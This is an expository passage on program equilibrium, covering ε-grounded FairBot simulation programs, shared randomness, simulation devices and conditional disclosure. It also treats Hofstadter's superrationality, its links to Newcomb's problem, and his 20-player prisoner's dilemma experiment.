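The programmer picks a small number ε, such as 0.1. If both players submit this program, the chain of simulations ends the first time a program cooperates outright. The chance that the chain reaches *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the programs stop with probability 1.

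Let *M* be the average number of nested simulations. With probability 1 − ε, the program starts one simulation, which leads to another *M* on average. So *M* = (1 − ε)(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = (1 − ε)/ε. The average is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

The chain has no maximum length. When ε is 0.1, about one chain in 200 reaches 50 nested simulations. Long chains could matter in practice. Filan took part in a tournament for prisoner's dilemma programs where the organisers disqualified any program that ran too long.

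The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on up to the real program. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate. Two programs that only copied each other could consistently both cooperate or both defect, but here the outright move determines which happens. If the programs defected outright with probability ε, both would always defect.

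### How large ε can be

If ε is too large, the other player can take advantage of the outright cooperation. Suppose Ann submits an ε-grounded FairBot and Bob submits a program that cooperates against it with probability *q*. Bob's program gets the same input in a simulation as in reality, so *q* is the same in both. Ann's program cooperates with probability *r* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Since the real and simulated programs make their random choices independently, Bob expects

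3*qr* + 5(1 − *q*)*r* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

Substituting for *r* turns this into

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

Bob gets 3 if his program always cooperates. Because the curve bends downwards, this is his best choice as long as its slope at *q* = 1, which is 1 − 3ε, isn't negative. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium if ε is at most one third.

A program may gain by defecting occasionally even when it wouldn't gain by always defecting, so checking only constant defection isn't enough. A program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is above one half. When ε is 0.4, it gets only 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times out of six gets slightly more than 3.

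The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as two thirds because the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 in that paper instead of 5.

A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε, so its expected payoff is 1 − ε, slightly less than the minimax payoff of 1. With ε at one third, it runs only two nested simulations on average against its own copy but loses a third of a point against a program that always defects. Like the proof-based FairBot, it also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, and so misses the payoff of 5 it would get by defecting.

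### A repeated game in a single round

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real choice to the last.

The limit of one third is also the same. Suppose a repeated game continues with probability 1 − ε after each round, and Ann plays tit for tat. If Bob defects once, he gains 2 in that round. If the game continues, he loses 3 in the next round, because he has to cooperate while Ann defects in order to restore cooperation. Defecting once therefore benefits him if 2 > 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε is above one third.

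Every round counts towards the payoff in the repeated game, whereas only the real choice, which corresponds to the last round, counts in the program game. This difference does not change the players' incentives. The repeated game reaches round *k* with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹, and round *k* is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹, so counting only the last round multiplies the weight of every round by ε.

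Oesterheld used this likeness to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round. Each program makes the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and responds as the strategy would. He proved that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies. But each program runs only one simulation, so it can respond only to the other player's last action, not to the whole history.

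One simulation is also weak evidence about a program that randomises. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which Ann can keep $3 or send it to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can either keep it all or return $4. Suppose Ann's program simulates Bob's once and sends the money only if the simulated program returns $4. If Bob's program returns $4 with probability *q*, his expected payoff in dollars is *q*(6 − 4*q*). This is highest when *q* is three quarters, where he gets $2.25 on average instead of the $2 he would get by always returning $4.

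If Ann's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if Bob's program is fair in both, Bob's expected payoff is *q*²(6 − 4*q*). This rises until *q* is 1, so Bob does best by always being fair, and Ann gets $4. This works because Bob's program can be fair without simulating Ann's. If both programs ran two simulations each, they might never finish.

### Why three players are harder

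A player with two opponents has a reason to simulate both. If every program does this with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the expected number of runs at the tenth level is about 357.

Let *h* be the probability that a program stops. It stops if it cooperates outright, which has probability ε, or if both of its simulations stop, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that *h* can't be more than ε/(1 − ε) if ε is below one half. When ε is 0.1, the programs stop at most one time in nine. They are sure to stop if ε is above one half, but then each cooperates outright more than half the time, whatever the others do.

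In some games, simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose three players each either cooperate, which gives everyone 1, or defect, which gives only the defector 2. Each program simulates one of the other two with probability 1 − ε and copies it, and otherwise cooperates. If one player switches to a program that defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with some probability *p*. Each of them copies either the deviator or the other player, so *p* = (1 − ε)(*q* + *p*)/2, which gives *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The deviator gains *q* by defecting and loses 2*p* from the others' defections, so it doesn't benefit overall if ε is at most one third.

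Random simulation works in this game because defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game where the defector's identity matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or fine one of them 3 points and give the points to the other. A defector gains 5, so a fine of 3 isn't enough to deter defection. Player 1 has to fine the defector, and the remaining player has to defect in response, so that the defector loses another 3.

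Suppose Player 1's program picks Player 2's program to simulate, and it defects. Player 2's program may have defected first, or it may have been punishing Player 3's program for defecting in a simulation of its own. Player 1's program can't tell which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues show that no choice of probabilities for simulating each player makes full cooperation an equilibrium for these programs.

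### Drawing the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the real programs are at step 3. Each of them runs all the programs at these earlier steps:

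| Step | Sequence the programs receive |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.04, ... |
| **1** | 0.81, 0.04, ... |
| **2** | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, ... |

Every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that runs it, so the chain is at most three levels deep, however many players there are. Each real program receives everyone's actions at steps 0, 1 and 2, which show who defected first. The sequence 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 doesn't show whether 0.62 came before 0.35, so a program that receives it can't determine whether it is in a simulation.

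The number of simulations still grows quickly. With three players at step 10, each program would start 1,048,575 simulations, because the programs at each step rerun all the earlier ones. But only 30 of these are distinct. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs store and reuse their results, their average running time is finite. Without storage, it is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below one half.

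Each program also has private random numbers, which a player could use to defect unpredictably. The simulations therefore mark any action that depends on private numbers as hidden, and the other programs can punish a player for hiding an action.

Cooper and colleagues use these programs to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. The players can achieve the average payoffs of any lottery over the outcomes, as long as each player's average is above their minimax payoff and ε is small enough. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one covers the average of 5 each in fight-or-relinquish, because the programs can also use the shared numbers to decide who fights.

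The programs need shared random numbers that no player can rig. Each player could include a random number in their program, and the programs could combine them, as in the jointly controlled lottery of Kalai and colleagues. But players can include only a limited number of digits, so the sequence they generate has a highest possible step. A program at that step can't be in a simulation and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that longer numbers would make this step too hard to find, and leave the question for future work.

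### When each program draws its own numbers

Without shared numbers, programs can still count their steps and simulate earlier ones, but they can no longer coordinate their punishments. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also try to run off with 14, or hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but if at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

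The first pirate's minimax payoff is therefore at most 9, and programs with shared numbers can support full cooperation. Now suppose each program draws its own numbers, and the first pirate's program defects with probability three quarters. It can do this so that all the simulations in a chain show the same choice. Each of the other programs then detects a defection at most three quarters of the time, independently of the others.

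If the others respond by hiring lawyers, both do so in only nine cases out of 16. The first pirate expects 14 × 7/16 + 9 × 9/16, or about 11.2, when defecting and about 9.4 when cooperating. The overall average is 10.75, more than 10. If the others respond by defecting, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

Other designs share this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs can't support full cooperation among the pirates if they learn about each other only through simulation, have no shared numbers, and don't punish opponents by refusing to stop. Tennenholtz's programs can support it without shared numbers because they compare texts and so always detect a deviation.

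The players don't need shared numbers when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishments happen at the same time. The game with the fines has payoffs of this kind. Player 1 fines whoever defected first, and the other two defect once anyone has. A player who defects with probability *q* gains 5*q* and loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε) on average, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most one sixth.

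Which equilibria simulation can support in general without shared numbers is still an open question.

### Watching a simulation of oneself

Kovarik and colleagues imagine a device that simulates all the players together and shows them the result before they choose, instead of having each program simulate the others.

A single simulation doesn't help players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have just watched a simulation know that they are in the real game and that nobody will see their move before choosing, so they defect. The simulated players see no simulation, but their moves can't stop the real players from defecting.

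The device therefore has to let the simulated players watch a simulation too, in which the players watch another, and so on. To make sure this eventually stops, the device has a small chance each time, say 1%, of not starting a simulation. The innermost players choose without seeing a simulation. The players one level up see those choices before making their own, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' choices affect the payoffs, but the simulated players care about those payoffs too.

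Suppose that both players cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in a simulation. Let *s* be the probability that the device starts a simulation at each level. A player who has just seen everyone cooperate is in the real game with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how many simulations they have seen. Defecting in the real game brings 5. In a simulation, defecting leads the real players to defect and get 1. Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − *s*) + *s* = 5 − 4*s*, compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperation is an equilibrium if *s* is at least one half. If the device fails to start a simulation 1% of the time, defecting is worth only 1.04.

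Kovarik and colleagues prove that playing with this device is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with probability *s* of another round after each round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues' programs with shared numbers can be seen as achieving roughly the same effect without a central device.

The calculation depends on the players' beliefs about where they are, and philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. They disagree mainly about cases where someone faces the same decision more than once without remembering it. That doesn't happen here, because before choosing, a player always sees how many simulations there were, and this number differs at every level. Two of the three methods that Kovarik and colleagues discuss therefore give 1 − *s*, and they treat the third as an exception.

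The reason to cooperate is also less controversial than in arguments based on the players' similarity. A player's choice may be the one the other player sees in a simulation, so it can influence what the other player does, which is a valid reason to cooperate under causal decision theory.

The device also allows unfair equilibria. One player could insist on being allowed to defect whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of 10, and threaten to defect forever if the other refused. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect that players would agree to use the device only if they thought it would make them all better off, because each has to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

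A more basic objection is that the players might be able to tell a simulation from reality. A capable agent might find an experiment that comes out differently in a simulation, or a conscious one might argue that no simulation could be conscious. An agent that could tell the difference would cooperate in every simulation and then defect in reality. This would also work against an ε-grounded FairBot, so all of these methods need simulations that the other player's agent can't recognise.

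### Revealing private information on conditions

Revealing private information can make cooperation possible, but it can also be dangerous. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the brink of war over territory. The first offers to divide it but doesn't know whether the second country's army is strong or weak. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong second country rejects it and goes to war.

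The second country could avoid this by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also find its weak point, which is in one of two places. The first country wouldn't launch a sneak attack if it had to guess which, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew the right place, it would attack. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even if it is strong and refusing them means war.

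With conditional disclosure, the second country admits inspectors only if the first has committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. If anyone deviates, the others share information with each other, but not with the deviator, so that they can coordinate the punishment.

They prove a folk theorem for this case. The players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player, whatever their private information, at least as much as they would expect if the others punished them in this way. This includes every efficient outcome. Verified disclosure removes a further requirement in an earlier result by the economist Françoise Forges, that agreements give nobody a reason to lie. Players in that result could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove what they knew.

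The devices in this proof recognise only the exact devices named in the agreement, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a version of the ε-grounded FairBot that uses simulation to check whether each of the other programs discloses its information and acts as agreed. Each level of simulation has its own random number, and every program at that level can read both that number and the next level's. The chain of simulations ends at the latest when two numbers in a row are below ε. The programs can't see which level they are on, because otherwise a program could behave well only in simulations.

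Unlike Cooper and colleagues' programs, these programs can read the exact probabilities with which the others randomise, so they need to simulate each opponent only one level down. This design is simpler, but it requires opponents to report their probabilities.

The result is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player who deviates sometimes goes unpunished when the others cooperate outright. If the highest payoff in the game is *u*, no player can gain more than *u*(1/(1 − ε)² − 1) by deviating. With a highest payoff of 5 and an ε of 0.01, that is about 0.1. To guarantee that it stops, the program also sometimes cuts off a simulation early, and it may then punish a program that would have cooperated.

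Sharing source code creates another problem, since the code may contain the information that the player wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate part of the program. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other's code inside a sealed box that lets out only the actions and the information that they agreed to disclose.

### Programs of different designs

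Players who write their programs independently may choose different methods. Oesterheld examined whether the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based programs. The table shows the outcome against each opponent if proof searches are unlimited.

| Opponent | What the opponent does | What the ε-grounded FairBot does |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **CIMCIC** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
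| **PrudentBot, original version** | Defects | Cooperates with probability ε |
| **PrudentBot, relaxed version** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **CliqueBot** | Defects | Cooperates with probability ε |

The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, the proof-based FairBot, so it certainly cooperates if DupocBot does. A proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, and the ε-grounded FairBot would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

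CIMCIC's task is easier because it only needs to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This implication follows directly from the definition of the ε-grounded FairBot.

PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the requirement to defecting with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, PrudentBot has to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot only 90% of the time for them to cooperate.

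Earlier work had covered most pairs of proof-based programs, and Oesterheld added the missing pair, PrudentBot and CIMCIC. Any two of DupocBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperate if their proof searches are unlimited. With the usual payoffs, each pair is also in equilibrium if ε is at most one third.

CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of these programs because none of them has the same text as CliqueBot. The ε-grounded FairBot is the only one of these programs that can cooperate with a neural network that nobody can analyse. But it has to run the network at every other level of the chain of simulations, so it is slow when the network is slow.

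Researchers call these programs robust but have no agreed definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the work of Cooper and colleagues at a conference found this strange. One natural requirement is that a program should respond only to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. This requirement doesn't specify how strictly the program should respond. Against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates 95.5% of the time, while DupocBot always defects because it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate.

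## Superrationality: expecting others to choose as you do

An ε-grounded FairBot has to run the other player's program, and DupocBot has to read it. Two people choosing in separate rooms can do neither, but if they think alike, each can learn something about the other's choice from their own. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter based a theory of cooperation on this idea and called players who reason this way superrational.

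He sets out the argument for a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players. Each player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice applies against each of the other 19, with the usual payoffs in dollars. If everyone cooperates, each gets $57, and if everyone defects, each gets $19. A lone defector gets $95 and leaves the others with $54 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns more by defecting.

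Hofstadter nevertheless argues that rational players will cooperate:

1. All the players face the same problem, and they all know it.
2. They all decide by reasoning alone, and they all know that too.
3. A valid argument convinces everyone who follows it, so if reasoning leads one player to an answer, it leads the others to the same answer.
4. Therefore, either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
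5. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate.

He compares the players to two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither can see the other's work. If one child first gets 49 and then finds her mistake, she changes her belief about the other child's answer without changing the answer itself. For the same reason, he thinks a player should cooperate even if the others' choices are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

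The 20 players can combine their choices in more than a million ways, but the argument rules out all except the two in which everyone chooses the same thing. A player doesn't need to follow the chain of predictions, because the others would reach the same conclusion she does.

Part of the regress remains in the assumptions, though. Each player has to assume that the others are rational, that they assume everyone else is rational, and so on. Hofstadter deals with this by defining superrational players as taking into account that they belong to a group of superrational players. This is as circular as the definition of a constrained maximiser. It describes a group in which the argument would work, but doesn't help a player find out whether she is in one.

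His friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game that shows how much this matters. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody can gain by pushing if the others hold back, so the only reason to push is the fear that someone else will.

If each of the other 19 has a 2% chance of pushing, holding back is worth $681 on average. If the chance is 12%, holding back is worth $88, and pushing is better. Similarity between the players makes the problem worse, because a player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and notes that quick thinkers may talk themselves into pushing sooner than slow ones. Wolf said he would push even if the other players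 were all logicians.

### When the best common choice is a gamble

Superrational players could also agree, without talking, to randomise. If both players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma cooperate with the same probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which increases with *p* up to *p* = 1. They therefore do best by cooperating for certain.

In other games, the best common choice is to randomize. Superrational players of fight-or-relinquish would each fight with probability 5/8 and get 3⅛ on average, the most they can both get without a shared lottery.

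Hofstadter's own example is the platonia dilemma, in which an oil trillionaire named Platonia writes to 20 leading rational thinkers. She offers $1 billion to anyone who sends her a telegram, provided that nobody else does. The players can't contact each other or share the prize.

Nobody wins if all 20 players send a telegram or if none do. So suppose each sends one with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) derives the best *p* for any number of players *n*. A player's chance of winning is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when 1 − *p* = (*n* − 1)*p*, so *p* = 1/*n*.

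Each of the 20 players should therefore roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen face. Exactly one telegram arrives about 38% of the time, none 36% of the time, and two or more the other 26%. Each player has a 1.9% chance of becoming a billionaire. With more players, the chance that somebody wins falls slightly, towards 1/*e*, or just under 37%.

A player who loses the roll is tempted to send a telegram anyway. If the other 19 obey their dice, all of them stay silent 38% of the time, so a player who always sends is about 20 times as likely to win as one who follows the rule. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. If the others do the same, all 20 send telegrams and nobody wins. For people who don't trust their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result. He thinks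 ordinary people might need this commitment device, but superrational players would not.

Standard game theory gives a different answer. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that every Nash equilibrium has at least one player who is certain to send a telegram. The best equilibria have exactly one sender, so somebody is sure to win. But 20 players in identical positions can't choose the sender by reasoning alone, because any argument that picked out one of them would apply equally to the rest.

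### A formal version

Tohmé and Viglizzo define superrationality for games in which all the players have the same actions. They call an action superrationally justifiable if it gives every player the highest payoff available when everyone picks the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma, only cooperation qualifies, and in Chicken, only giving way does. Each player gets a payoff of 3 if both choose these actions, but neither outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

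Every symmetric game, meaning one in which swapping the players' roles changes nothing, has at least one action that every player would most like everyone to choose. Players who choose alike in these games get equal payoffs, so the best common action for one is also the best for the others. When players have different interests, they may disagree about which common action is best, and the definition of superrationality then gives no answer.

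Superrational players don't always do better than players in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two people get 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. They each get 1 in either of the equilibria where their actions differ. Superrational players have to follow the same rule, so the best they can do is each toss a coin and get one half on average.

In game theory, a player's type is a complete description of their beliefs, including their beliefs about the other players' beliefs. A player with a superrational type is certain that all the others have this same type and that they will all play the same superrationally justifiable action. Because the type refers to itself, it replaces an endless list of beliefs about beliefs.

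These beliefs alone don't produce cooperation, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate can get 5 by defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that players of this type take the action they expect from the others. They prove that if a symmetric game has only one superrationally justifiable action, superrational types who follow this rule will all play it.

The theorem follows almost directly from the rule, but a sceptic would reject the rule. Its defenders compare it with Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's conditions for reaching a Nash equilibrium, which also require the players to know what the others will do. The two theories make similarly strong assumptions about beliefs, but Nash players choose the best reply to the action they expect, while superrational players copy it.

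The theorem also requires a unique best common action. In an example from Tohmé and Viglizzo, two players each pick *a*, *b* or *c*, and get nothing if their picks differ. Matching on *a* or *b* gives each player 3, while matching on *c* gives each player 2. Since *a* and *b* are tied for best, one superrational player could pick *a* while the other picks *b*. If nothing distinguishes *a* from *b*, each player can only guess between them, and the average payoff is 1.5. They would do better to both pick *c*, which they can single out because no other action has the same payoff.

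### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

The science writer Martin Gardner, one of the friends to whom Hofstadter posed his 20-player game, said it reminded him of Newcomb's paradox. In this problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

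People who take both boxes argue that the $1 million is already there or it isn't, so taking both gets them an extra $1,000 either way. People who take only one box point out that those who take one nearly always get $1 million, while those who take both nearly always get $1,000.

The political scientist Steven Brams linked this problem to the prisoner's dilemma in 1975. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. He starts by removing the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to make one.

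The best process of this kind is a simulation. Someone could build a replica of you, give it the same choice, and pay you the million only if the replica leaves its $1,000. Replicas can be more or less accurate, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same position. Suppose, then, that Ann and Bob each decide whether to take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves theirs.

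| | Bob leaves the $1,000 | Bob takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann leaves the $1,000** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **Ann takes the $1,000** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the $1,000 counts as defecting.

Philosophers still argue about whether Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. According to Badici, José Luis Bermúdez objected that someone in Newcomb's problem chooses against fixed circumstances, while a player in a game chooses against another chooser. Badici replies that Newcomb's problem involves enough game theory for a pair of Newcomb problems to count as a game. Bermúdez also argued that players who are sure they will choose alike have ruled out the outcomes in which one exploits the other, so they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. But the players don't have to be sure, because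 Lewis calculated that the two ways of reasoning conflict as soon as the replica is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about both problems for the same reason. Suppose Ann plays a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *c*. Under causal decision theory, her choice can't change *c*, so she expects 3*c* from cooperating and 1 + 4*c* from defecting, which is always more. Under evidential decision theory, she uses a different *c* for each choice, because her cooperation would be evidence that Bob is cooperating too.

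Scott Buresh, another of the friends, shows that a player can treat himself as typical and still reason causally. He found himself wanting to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate. Then he held that number fixed, worked out what each choice would earn, and defected. His estimate was close, as six of the 20 players cooperated. Hofstadter complained that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others and then forgot that they would be making the same calculation.

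### How alike the players have to be

Evidential reasoning doesn't need the players to match every time. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will choose as she does with probability *m*, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets R when they match and S when they don't, so she expects *m*R + (1 − *m*)S. If she defects, she expects *m*P + (1 − *m*)T. Cooperating is better when

*m*(R − P) > (1 − *m*)(T − S),

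which is the same as

*m* > (T − S)/(R + T − S − P).

With the usual payoffs, this is 5/(3 + 5 − 0 − 1), or 5/7, so Ann should cooperate if she thinks the chance of a match is above about 71%. At 5/7, both choices are worth about 2.14. If the chance of a match is 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.6.

The threshold is much higher than Lewis's because defecting gains a player more relative to what the other player's cooperation is worth. In Lewis's version, defecting gains a player only $1,000, while the other's cooperation is worth $1 million, so even very weak evidence about the other's choice is enough to favour cooperating. Putting his payoffs into the formula gives 1,001,000/2,000,000, his 50.05%.

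Ann might also think Bob is more predictable when she cooperates than when she defects, or the reverse. If he cooperates with probability *a* when she cooperates and *b* when she defects, she should cooperate if 3*a* is more than 1 + 4*b*. If *b* is 0.2, for example, *a* has to be above 0.6. If Bob would cooperate at least half the time even when Ann defects, no degree of similarity between them makes cooperating the better choice, because defecting is worth at least as much to her as certain mutual cooperation.

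These probabilities have to reflect how much Ann can infer about Bob's choice from her own, so a high rate of matching isn't enough. If 90% of people defect, two strangers who choose independently will match 82% of the time, well above 71%. But Bob is no more likely to cooperate if Ann does, so she should still defect.

### Whether likeness is a reason to cooperate

Sidney Nagel, who also took part in Hofstadter's trial, wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but couldn't justify doing so. His choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he treated theirs as fixed and defected. Lewis takes the same view, however alike the players are. Even if Ann were certain that Bob would decide as she does, Lewis would still say she should defect, because her choice doesn't affect Bob's and she gets more by defecting whichever he chooses.

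Leslie (1991) thinks this gives too much weight to causation. He imagines a universe with two halves, where a perfect double in the other half does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird in his own. He says he "quasi-causes" the other bird's death. No influence passes between the halves, but he argues that quasi-causing something is as good as truly causing it for making sure it happens.

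Defenders of cooperation can also point out that two people who reason like Hofstadter get 3 each, while two who reason like Lewis get 1. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to causal decision theory. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about a student who receives a series of electric shocks because she follows that theory, gives one of the standard replies: agents like her only ever have bad outcomes to choose from, so picking the least bad is no embarrassment. Likewise, a causal reasoner who plays against her replica faces a defector, so her real options are 1 and 0, and she takes the 1. Defenders of cooperation answer that she should count mutual cooperation as available, since she would have had it if she had been the kind of person who cooperates. The two sides therefore disagree about what an option is, and the payoffs can't settle that.

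Binmore has an objection that doesn't depend on causal decision theory being right. He accepts that two rational players in the same position will choose alike, but argues that they do so because each makes the rational choice. To find out which choice is rational, Ann has to consider what would happen if she did something else, and she can't assume that Bob would also depart from the rational choice.

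Suppose cooperating is rational, so Bob cooperates. If Ann considers defecting, she has to suppose that Bob remains rational and still cooperates, so she would get 5, which means cooperating wasn't rational. Now suppose defecting is rational. If Ann cooperated, Bob would still defect and she would get 0, so she has no reason to change, and defecting is the only choice that can be rational. Binmore raised a similar point against the comparison with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has to be right even about people who choose irrationally.

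This is a serious problem for step 3 of Hofstadter's argument, which relies entirely on the players' rationality. It is less serious if the players match for some other reason. Lewis notes that two people can also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. If Bob is a perfect replica of Ann, he will make the same mistakes she does, so she can expect him to match her even if she departs from the rational choice. But few people ever play against a replica, and Ann would need good evidence that an ordinary opponent shares her mistakes.

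Another objection is that Ann may already know enough about herself that her choice gives her no further evidence about Bob. Suppose she and Bob tend to match because they have similar inclinations. Before she decides, Ann notices that she feels inclined to cooperate, and concludes that Bob will cooperate with probability 0.8. She has already taken her inclination into account, so her choice wouldn't change this probability. She expects 2.4 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting, so she should defect even under evidential decision theory.

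*Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* examines two arguments of this kind and argues that no such argument can reconcile the two theories in general. One difficulty is that people don't always know their own reasons before they act. Another is that Bob may resemble Ann even in the last step of her reasoning. If he is a good enough replica, he also notices an inclination to cooperate, concludes that Ann will probably cooperate, and is tempted to take advantage of it. Ann then learns from her final decision how he responds to that temptation, which she couldn't learn from her inclination alone. Hofstadter similarly argues that if you change your mind, and the other players can see the logic that changed it, you should expect them to have changed theirs too.

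The objection therefore applies to players who are alike only in their general inclinations, but not to close copies who deliberate in the same way. Most real opponents fall somewhere between these two cases.

The argument may also assume what it sets out to prove. In standard game theory, too, rational players in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma choose alike, because they both defect. Both sides therefore accept step 4 and disagree about step 5, which treats the two outcomes as if a player could choose between them. If there is already one rational answer, no player has that choice, and preferring $57 doesn't make cooperation the answer, any more than preferring 49 would make 49 the answer to 507 divided by 13.

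Hofstadter half concedes this. He tells the reader to take their pick between the two outcomes, then calls this advice completely misleading, because the players are working out an answer, not picking one. He also says that the more convinced a player is of an answer, the more certain she should be that the others have reached it too, whether it is C or D. A confident group of defectors is therefore as consistent as a confident group of cooperators, and something else has to decide between them. In the FairBot programs, the rule for acting on proofs decides. Here, it has to be the principle that a player should choose the action that would be best if everyone chose it, which his opponents deny.

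Evidential decision theory can repair the argument. Ann needs only to be unsure what she will do and to think that her choice is good evidence of Bob's; she doesn't have to assume that only one answer is rational. She can then compare the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, and cooperate if the chance of a match is above 5/7. This version doesn't assume its conclusion, but it gives up the certainty of the original. It persuades only people who accept evidential decision theory, and even for them the conclusion depends on how alike the players are.

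### What people do

Hofstadter tried his 20-player game on friends, with prize money from *Scientific American*. He sent each of them a letter that explained the payoffs, told them not to consult anyone, and asked them to telephone the same day with a choice and a reason. He wrote that they were all very bright, and about equally so. He also told them to try to make as much money as possible for themselves, and not to worry about whether others earned more.

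Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Any one of the cooperators would have earned $39 by defecting instead.

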